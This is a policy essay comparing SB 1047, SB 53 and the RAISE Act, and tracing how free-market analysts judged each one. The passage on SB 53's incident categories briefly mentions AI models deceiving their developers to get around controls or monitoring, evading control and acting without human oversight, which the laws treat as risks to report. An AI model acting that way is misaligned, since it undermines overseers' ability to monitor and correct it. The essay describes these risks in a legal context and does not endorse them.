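# Why Free-Market Critics of SB 1047 Split over California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

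## SB 1047 and the free-market case against it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and face lawsuits if they failed. Free-market and libertarian policy analysts in the United States largely opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. California and New York later passed narrower laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Some of the analysts who had opposed SB 1047 accepted or praised the new laws, while others objected to them too. They split because they had opposed SB 1047 for different reasons.

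All three measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models are trained on broad data and can write code, answer scientific questions or hold a conversation. Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers instead use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26. The leading models in 2024 were still below that threshold. AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* estimated that training had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, and that the next generation would probably cross the threshold.

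People who fear a catastrophe from these models mainly worry that a malicious user could get expert help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, or that a model acting with little supervision could do damage nobody asked for. Some of the people who build the models share the fear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who count human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. The evidence for such catastrophic risks is thinner than for everyday harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) drew on an international review that put scams and biased output among the established harms, and AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among those with unclear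 but growing evidence. Expert forecasts of when society-wide harm might occur ranged from a few months to several decades away.

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk. The bill's text changed substantially between February and August 2024, so a judgment of it is hard to interpret without knowing when it was made. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, late amendments removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate by 30 to 9.

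The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The duties all concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did them, and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

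Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol", which the industry calls a safety framework. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and then follow it. The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer also had to test the model for dangerous capabilities, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

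From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement to the state's Attorney General, and the company would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds.

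The Attorney General could sue over any violation. If the violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model with $200 million of training compute, that meant up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of competitors, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024)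 described the bill as a statutory form of negligence that the state could enforce before anyone came to harm.

### The critics

Open-source programmers, start-ups, investors, academics and several members of Congress opposed SB 1047. So did market-liberal analysts, meaning writers and think-tank researchers who by default favour markets and oppose new regulation, whether or not they call themselves libertarian. Four people matter most for what followed.

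Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, wrote about the bill repeatedly in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In its first post, he said he wrote from a "classical liberal and un-apologetically pro-progress perspective". He still saw a role for government, mainly in providing security, upholding the rule of law and protecting property. Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. *The high price of regulating AI*, a commentary that the institute lists among its press coverage, sums up his outlook as "permissionless innovation", meaning that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should deal with particular abuses.

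Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, made their case in a joint letter to Wiener and the legislature in June 2024, which the center published. They gave themselves no political label and based their objections on compliance costs, competition and California's tax receipts, not on liberty as such. Thierer and staff of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC Action also signed, but Ball did not. The signatories were judging an early version of the bill, which still included the Frontier Model Division and criminal penalties. In late August, after the amendments, R Street joined a different coalition in asking Newsom for a veto. That letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), shows which complaints remained.

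### Five kinds of objection

The critics objected to liability for other people's misuse, the bill's effect on open models, regulating models instead of uses, regulating too early, and one state legislating for the whole country. Most critics held several of these views, which hid how much the views differ.

Critics used their sharpest language about liability for misuse. Under early versions of the bill, a developer could avoid most of the other duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no "hazardous capability", even when used by strangers. A developer that would not certify this could still train and release the model, but only after taking precautions that Ball thought could take months, and only if it could monitor users and shut the model down. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published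 in April 2024, Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. He argued that nobody can give that guarantee for a general-purpose tool, and that it was unclear what would even count as use. It might include a phishing email to a water treatment plant, if the sender had written it with GPT-4. Wiener replied that the perjury charge was for extreme cases of lying to the government. Ball answered in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* that the new regulator would draft the jury instructions for such cases. Those instructions would take into account how a developer's safety plan compared with other companies' plans, at a time when experts disagreed about good practice and outsiders did not know what the leading companies did.

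The amendments addressed much of this criticism. They removed the perjury penalty and replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard familiar from negligence law. A single phishing email would have fallen far short of the final definition of critical harm. But Ball still argued in October that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a technology changing this fast, or how much a model had to contribute to a harm before it had "materially enabled" it. The August coalition thought that no redrafting would help, because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

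The liability problem was most acute for open models. The developer of an open model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot then monitor what people do with the model or take it back. The June signatories predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier, and warned that safety research would suffer because researchers use open models to study how AI systems work inside. The drafters made a concession here too, and the final shutdown duty reached only models under the developer's control, as Ball acknowledged to Rozenshtein and colleagues. The duty of care, however, still extended to copies and to copies combined with other software. Ball said he had never believed supporters who explained how such a law could coexist with much stronger open models. The text gave him some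 grounds for doubt, because a developer who expected a future model to be dangerous without safeguards could not easily justify giving it to people able to remove them.

Thierer objected mainly to what the bill targeted. The day after the veto, in the R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, he called it a core principle that regulation should address "real-world outputs and system performance" and leave underlying capabilities alone. He argued that American agencies already work this way, with the Federal Aviation Administration handling algorithms in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration handling those in medicine, while courts award damages for harms the agencies miss. The June letter added an argument about thresholds. Because computing gets cheaper, one company could pay $100 million to train a model and be regulated forever, while a competitor that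 trained an equal model for less six months later would not be regulated at all. OpenAI's o1 models, released two weeks before the veto, strengthened that point. They gained much of their ability by using more computing time on each answer, and Ball noted that they led the benchmarks while apparently staying under the bill's threshold.

The argument for regulating uses is weakest for the harms SB 1047 targeted. Airlines and hospitals have regulators, but a person who wants help with a pathogen does not, and criminal law usually punishes that person only after the harm, when a penalty does little for the victims. Ball did not want a rulebook for uses either. He feared separate AI rules for dentistry, construction and plumbing, and preferred what he called conduct-based regulation, which starts from existing law on how people and firms should behave and adds to it where experience reveals a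 gap. His example of a gap was malicious deepfakes.

Critics who called the rules premature made two different arguments. The first was that the danger was imaginary. In April Ball had called the bill's scenarios "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", and the August coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. If that were right, any duty to guard against the danger would be a waste of money. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to commit these crimes and that AI could make them easier. By October, though, Ball was arguing that the risks were serious but nobody knew what form regulation should take. He said the whole debate depended on how fast capabilities would grow, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew far more about this than the public. He advised seeking "transparency and insight"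 before writing preventive rules.

That led him to praise part of the bill he had fought. He said that publishing safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry" and would also have helped clarify what reasonable care meant. This fits his complaint in May, because a court cannot sensibly compare a company's plan with its rivals' plans when the plans are secret. He also thought that audits of the plans and protection for whistleblowers might be worth saving in a separate state or federal law.

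He would have preferred a federal one because the remaining objection was to a state making rules for the whole country. SB 1047 applied to any developer that did business in California, which in practice meant every major AI company. Ball recalled that Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, had himself described the bill as approximately federal. Thierer warned of a "compliance nightmare" if other states did the same. This objection also applies to mild state laws, though less is at stake.

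### The veto and the expert report

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, used some of these arguments and rejected the rest. He wrote that a test based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and held that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

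Readers on both sides found this puzzling. Rozenshtein pointed out that worry about small models is a reason to regulate more of them. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the line about safety protocols was hard to reconcile with a veto, since in his view the bill would mainly have required companies that spent $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow such a protocol. But his summary leaves out the duty of reasonable care and the ban on risky releases, and a governor could want the protocols without those provisions.

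Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their group published its report in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. The group took a position between the two camps on whether regulation was premature. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes simulation, expert prediction and historical comparison as well as past harm, and observed that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also accepted that early rules built on thin evidence might turn out useless. They therefore favoured policies that produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices, and the state would help others check it through whistleblower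 protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents. One of their warnings came from the tobacco industry, which had suppressed independent research into its own product.

AI companies' assessments of their models changed after the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both assessments concerned capability, so the August coalition could still have said that no mass-casualty attack had taken place. But the coalition had also relied on a study concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat, and that study had become a poor basis for policy.

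Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described it as a narrower, "light-touch" measure centred on transparency. SB 1047's opponents had never needed to agree on whether a law confined to disclosure would answer their objections. Ball had wanted to keep SB 1047's published safety plans and perhaps its audits, while Thierer had listed its "reporting and auditing rules" among the mandates he considered onerous.

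## What makes a law transparency-only

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both called transparency laws. A transparency-only law requires developers to publish and report information, without regulating how they build a model or when they release it. SB 53 goes a little further, and the version of RAISE that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought RAISE close to the California law.

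### Five duties

A law on frontier models can require a developer to publish a safety plan, report dangerous incidents to the state, and follow the plan it published. It can also set an adequacy standard, which requires the plan or the safeguards to be reasonable and not merely disclosed, and it can forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous.

Suppose a company's published plan promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but the company skips the tests for one model because a competitor is about to launch. If the law only requires publication, the company has not broken it unless it pretends the tests took place. If the law also requires companies to follow their plans, skipping the tests is a violation even if the company admits it openly. A rival that never promised outside tests would not be in violation unless the law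 also had an adequacy standard, which would let a court decide that any reasonable plan would have included them. A release ban could stop even a company that had run every test, if the results were bad enough.

SB 1047 would have imposed five duties on developers. Only two of them, publishing plans and reporting incidents, are pure transparency, because they change what outsiders know and leave every decision about the model to the developer. Requiring a company to follow its own plan falls in between, since the state enforces the rule but the company writes it. The other two, an adequacy standard and a release ban, also let the state help decide how much safety is enough.

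### SB 53 as signed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after the Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The signed act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

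Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (the act calls it a frontier AI framework) and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company will take in response, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control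 of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics but doesn't prescribe the approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by the policy analyst Justine Gluck, points out that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan, so long as the plan covered the ten topics and was truthful.

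SB 53 goes beyond disclosure because it requires large developers to follow the plans they publish. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when one "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Legislators intended this. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that when the bill was in committee in July, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explained that companies would define their own protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them".

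The company can still change its framework at any time, including to loosen it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The act doesn't require it to publish the new version before relying on it. On a literal reading, the company could drop its promise of outside tests on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. Outsiders would have some indication of the change at release, because the report due then must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. The duty to follow the framework is therefore strongest against a company that departs from its framework without changing it.

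That release report is a separate document that developers in both tiers must publish before or when they release a new frontier model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Either can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

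Developers in both tiers must send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
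- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers near misses. A company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt.

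Part of what people call transparency in SB 53 is disclosure to the state, and the public will see little of it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary that doesn't name companies. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of models they use internally, every three months by default.

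The act's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers in both tiers may not silence or punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. These lawsuits matter most at smaller developers, because the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

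### What SB 53 lost on the way

When the Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that it gained publication and reporting duties in July, after Newsom's expert group had published its report. Bauer-Kahan's committee then made those duties stricter. Before the bill passed in September, legislators removed much of what the committee had added and some earlier provisions.

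The biggest loss was independent audits, because removing them weakened the duty to follow the safety plan more than any change to that duty's wording could. The July amendments, set out in full by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company was following its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge compliance. A short summary would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee's staff compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams, and chose the late start because few qualified auditors existed. Without audits, the Attorney General has to learn of violations from the company's own documents, an incident report, a whistleblower or a leak.

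SB 53 also lost a requirement, present in the July text, that large developers publish risk assessments for internally used models on their websites. The confidential summaries replaced these public assessments. A company may use a new model for its own research long before selling access to it, and the committee's staff warned in July that the most serious risks might emerge in that period.

The signed act also omits several smaller disclosures that the July text would have required. Companies would have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and to report any theft of weights, whether or not it led to injury. They would also have had to publish their reasons for releasing a model, the limits they had placed on outside testers, and whether they could shut the model down.

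The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the other changes in September. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, including the outside specialists companies hire to attack their models and find weaknesses. The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a large developer, and the state's Department of Technology will instead make yearly recommendations to the legislature. A new clause blocked cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

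Some changes made the bill stricter for companies. The July text would have given developers 30 days to correct a minor violation before facing a penalty, but the signed act does not. Business groups complained in September that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million. The signed act also requires developers to "comply with" their plan, whereas the July text required them to "write, implement" and publish one. This made the duty to follow the plan more explicit, even as the rest of the bill shrank.

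### RAISE as the legislature passed it

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. When the Senate passed it on 12 June 2025, Gounardes asked in a statement (New York State Senate, 2025) whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison fits because the bill, like a seatbelt rule, regulates the product itself and not just what its maker discloses.

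The passed text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It set no revenue threshold. A frontier model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Only the final training run counted towards a model's cost, at average market prices for cloud computing.

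A large developer had to publish a "safety and security protocol", give state officials a nearly complete copy on request, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. These were disclosure and record-keeping duties. The protocol also had to describe "reasonable protections" that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and the developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. These two requirements set standards of adequacy for the plan and for the company's conduct. The text did not expressly require a developer to comply with its protocol, as SB 53 does for its frameworks. But it did require the developer to implement the protocol, and a company that ignored its published protocol could hardly have claimed to have implemented it.

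The passed text also banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Who would decide what was unreasonable became one of the main disputes about the bill. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing.

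Incident reports were due within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. They covered near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Theft of weights, unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of safety controls and a model acting on its own initiative all counted if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the release ban by ordering a company to hold back a model.

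The duties in this version of RAISE were closer to SB 1047's than to SB 53's, though the bill was lighter than SB 1047 in other ways. It had no shutdown requirement, and its duties began before deployment rather than before training. It also partly addressed the objection about liability for other people's misuse. Harm caused by a third person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Both of the California committee's analyses describe the bill as including whistleblower protections, and the July analysis also lists third-party audits, but they relied on an earlier print, and the text that passed contains neither provision.

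### RAISE as amended

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. The rewrite, Senate Bill 8828, passed the Senate in January and the Assembly in March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

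The new text, also published by the New York State Senate, replaces the main article of the passed bill with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It drops the adequacy standards, the ban on dangerous releases, and the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, its two tiers, and its $500 million revenue test match California's. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, as in California. The new text also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

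New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will share the cost of running it. Every two years they must file a statement that identifies their major owners and gives contact details, or pay $1,000 for each day it is missing. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The state can therefore keep models out of New York over paperwork and fees, but not because a model is dangerous.

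The new office can also write rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York's list of disclosures could grow without another vote in the legislature. The final law has no whistleblower rules, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts did.

Neither state's law displaces common-law liability. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) leaves all existing rights and remedies in place, and SB 53 has a similar clause. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, and a court could find the developer's precautions unreasonable. Neither law lets the Attorney General sue over unreasonable precautions before anyone is hurt, which SB 1047 and the passed version of RAISE would have allowed.

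| | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Keep to the plan | Yes | Yes, through the duty to implement it | Yes |
| Meet an adequacy standard | No | Yes | No |
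| Withhold a dangerous model | No | Yes | No |
| Test for a large developer | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A model above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in computing | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership filing |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, for safety staff | None | None |
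| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for ownership filings |

### Three companies under three texts

The first example is an established lab with $2 billion in annual revenue, which has spent $300 million on computing to train a model above 10^26 operations and offers it in both states. It counts as a large developer under all three texts. If it is the company that promised outside tests for biological risk and then skipped them, it faces a penalty under SB 53 of up to $1 million, which is 0.05 per cent of its annual revenue. The amended RAISE Act sets the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for the next. Under RAISE as passed, the penalty could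 have reached $10 million, and the Attorney General could also have argued that releasing the model without the tests created an unreasonable risk. If the lab had never promised the tests, the Attorney General would have no case over the missing tests under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, but the case about unreasonable risk under RAISE as passed would be just as strong.

A lab with no revenue that has spent $150 million on computing to train one such model would have been a large developer under RAISE as passed, with the same duties and penalties as the established lab. Under SB 53 it is only a frontier developer. It must publish the short release report, report incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements and respect its safety employees' right to speak. It does not need a safety framework, and the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty under the act if it neglects the duties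 it does have. The amended RAISE Act treats it much the same way, but gives it 72 hours to report incidents and has no whistleblower rules.

If a company with large revenues controlled this lab, the parent's revenue would count and the lab would be a large developer in both states. If the lab had spent the $150 million on two models at $75 million each, or partly on salaries and failed experiments, RAISE as passed might not have covered it, because no single training run would have cost more than $100 million.

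The revenue test spares young companies, but a lab's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Newsom's expert group had cautioned against generic tests based on company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. Business groups quoted this warning in September when arguing against SB 53. The legislature conceded part of the point in the act's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need another law.

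The last company is a startup that downloads another developer's open model and adapts it for, say, drug discovery. The startup has no duties under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because both apply to companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 would have covered the startup if its fine-tuning had been large and expensive enough.

Two clauses in RAISE as passed are relevant to the startup. The first covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. But its maker had no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so the clause mainly reached small models from big labs. The second clause moved the duties to anyone who acquired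 full intellectual property rights in a frontier model from a developer that kept none. A startup would therefore have become a large developer by buying a model outright, but not by using one under an ordinary licence.

The startup's use of the model may still create work for the company that trained it. Developers must report incidents involving their frontier models, and SB 53 does not settle whether a version that someone else has heavily modified still counts as theirs. Business groups had asked California to exclude such versions, but the signed act contains no such exclusion. Hochul's memorandum only partly addressed the question. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the memorandum allowed developers to describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated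 party had modified.

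## Who endorsed, accepted or opposed the new laws

Market-liberal analysts could take one of four positions on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They could endorse a law, by recommending it or offering it as a model for others. They could accept it as worth doing, or at least tolerable. They could oppose the law because they disliked its other provisions or wanted Congress to act instead, without objecting to a legal duty on developers to publish safety information. Or they could oppose any such duty.

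When critics attack a bill for its audits and release ban, it is often unclear whether they would also oppose a law with neither. The date of each judgment also matters, because both bills changed so much. SB 53 still required audits in August 2025, and all the analysts discussed here judged RAISE before New York rewrote it in 2026.

### Dean Ball

Ball had been one of SB 1047's most persistent critics. By August 2025 he had left a job as a White House AI adviser and become a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. On 21 August he reviewed SB 53 and RAISE together in *What's up with the States?*, a post on Hyperdimensional. He found them "in line with many policies I myself have advocated for" and hoped the United States could use them as the basis for a lighter alternative to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. He also said the drafters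 had shown technical understanding and restraint, which he called "worthy of applause".

That amounts to an endorsement, since he wanted other governments to move towards the same approach, but he qualified it heavily. He applauded the way the drafters had worked, and thought they deserved applause even from readers who disliked the substance of the laws. He had five complaints about the substance himself, and admitted that he did not entirely see whom the laws would help.

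The signed version of SB 53 largely resolved two of the five concerns Ball had raised about an earlier draft. He had worried that audits would turn safety plans into a box-checking exercise, and legislators then removed the audits. He had also expected a very large number of reports about models deceiving their developers, and suggested limiting the reporting duty to deception that posed a material risk. The signed act contains a similar limit.

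Ball's praise for RAISE is weaker evidence. He wrote that it mostly matched SB 53, except that it lacked audits and a public computing plan, and that both laws would let developers alone decide what their safety protocols should be. But RAISE as passed also set an adequacy standard and banned dangerous releases, and Ball discussed neither. His description fits the 2026 rewrite much better than the bill then on Hochul's desk. The post shows that he approved of frontier disclosure laws in both states, but not that he would have accepted those two provisions.

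In early September, just after the legislature cut the audits from SB 53, Ball discussed the bill with Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. In *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he gave it a roughly 75 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of the month, which it did. He was cooler about its merits than in August. He doubted that it would calm the public's fears about AI, because he did not think the average American would trust AI companies more if they had to disclose how they reduced biological risks. Still, he said, "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". On those words alone, he accepted the bill but did not endorse it.

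After the signing, Ball went further and endorsed the core of SB 53 as national policy. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he proposed a federal law that would make frontier developers disclose how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and he wrote that this duty "builds off" the new California law. The same proposal would have stopped states from enacting AI disclosure mandates for three years.

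His tone had changed again by 15 January 2026, less than a month after Hochul signed RAISE. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), he complained that legislators were now calling almost anything a transparency bill, and that "transparency" no longer implied light regulation. His examples included a New York proposal to make every developer of generative AI list the web address of every source of its training data, and a Missouri bill to require a label on any image modified with AI. He did not mention SB 53 or RAISE, so the post does not retract his earlier comments on them.

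### Early opposition to RAISE

Before the New York legislature voted in June 2025, a coalition wrote to its leaders to oppose RAISE. Most signatories to the letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, were trade associations, but R Street itself and TechFreedom, another Washington think tank, also signed. Neil Chilson signed in a personal capacity, with his post at the Abundance Institute listed for identification only.

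The coalition opposed a version of RAISE that required annual independent audits and tied fines to what a company had spent on computing. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill. The signatories also feared that developers might need the state's approval before releasing or significantly updating a model, which the final text did not require. They called the bill "premature" and asked New York to concentrate on specific misuses of AI and on enforcing existing law. They neither proposed nor argued against a duty to publish safety plans, which left open what they would think of a law confined to disclosure.

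Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute took a similar position in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), published the day before the Senate passed the bill. He called the bill's goal "admirable" but expected it to add more paperwork than safety. He too was describing the version that still included audits. He objected, among other things, that a developer whose model had passed an independent audit would still have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness before releasing it. The passed text removed that overlap by dropping the audit but kept the standard, so the change probably didn't satisfy him. Rinehart listed transparency among the bill's many requirements but didn't say whether he would object to it alone.

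### The Reason Foundation's two verdicts

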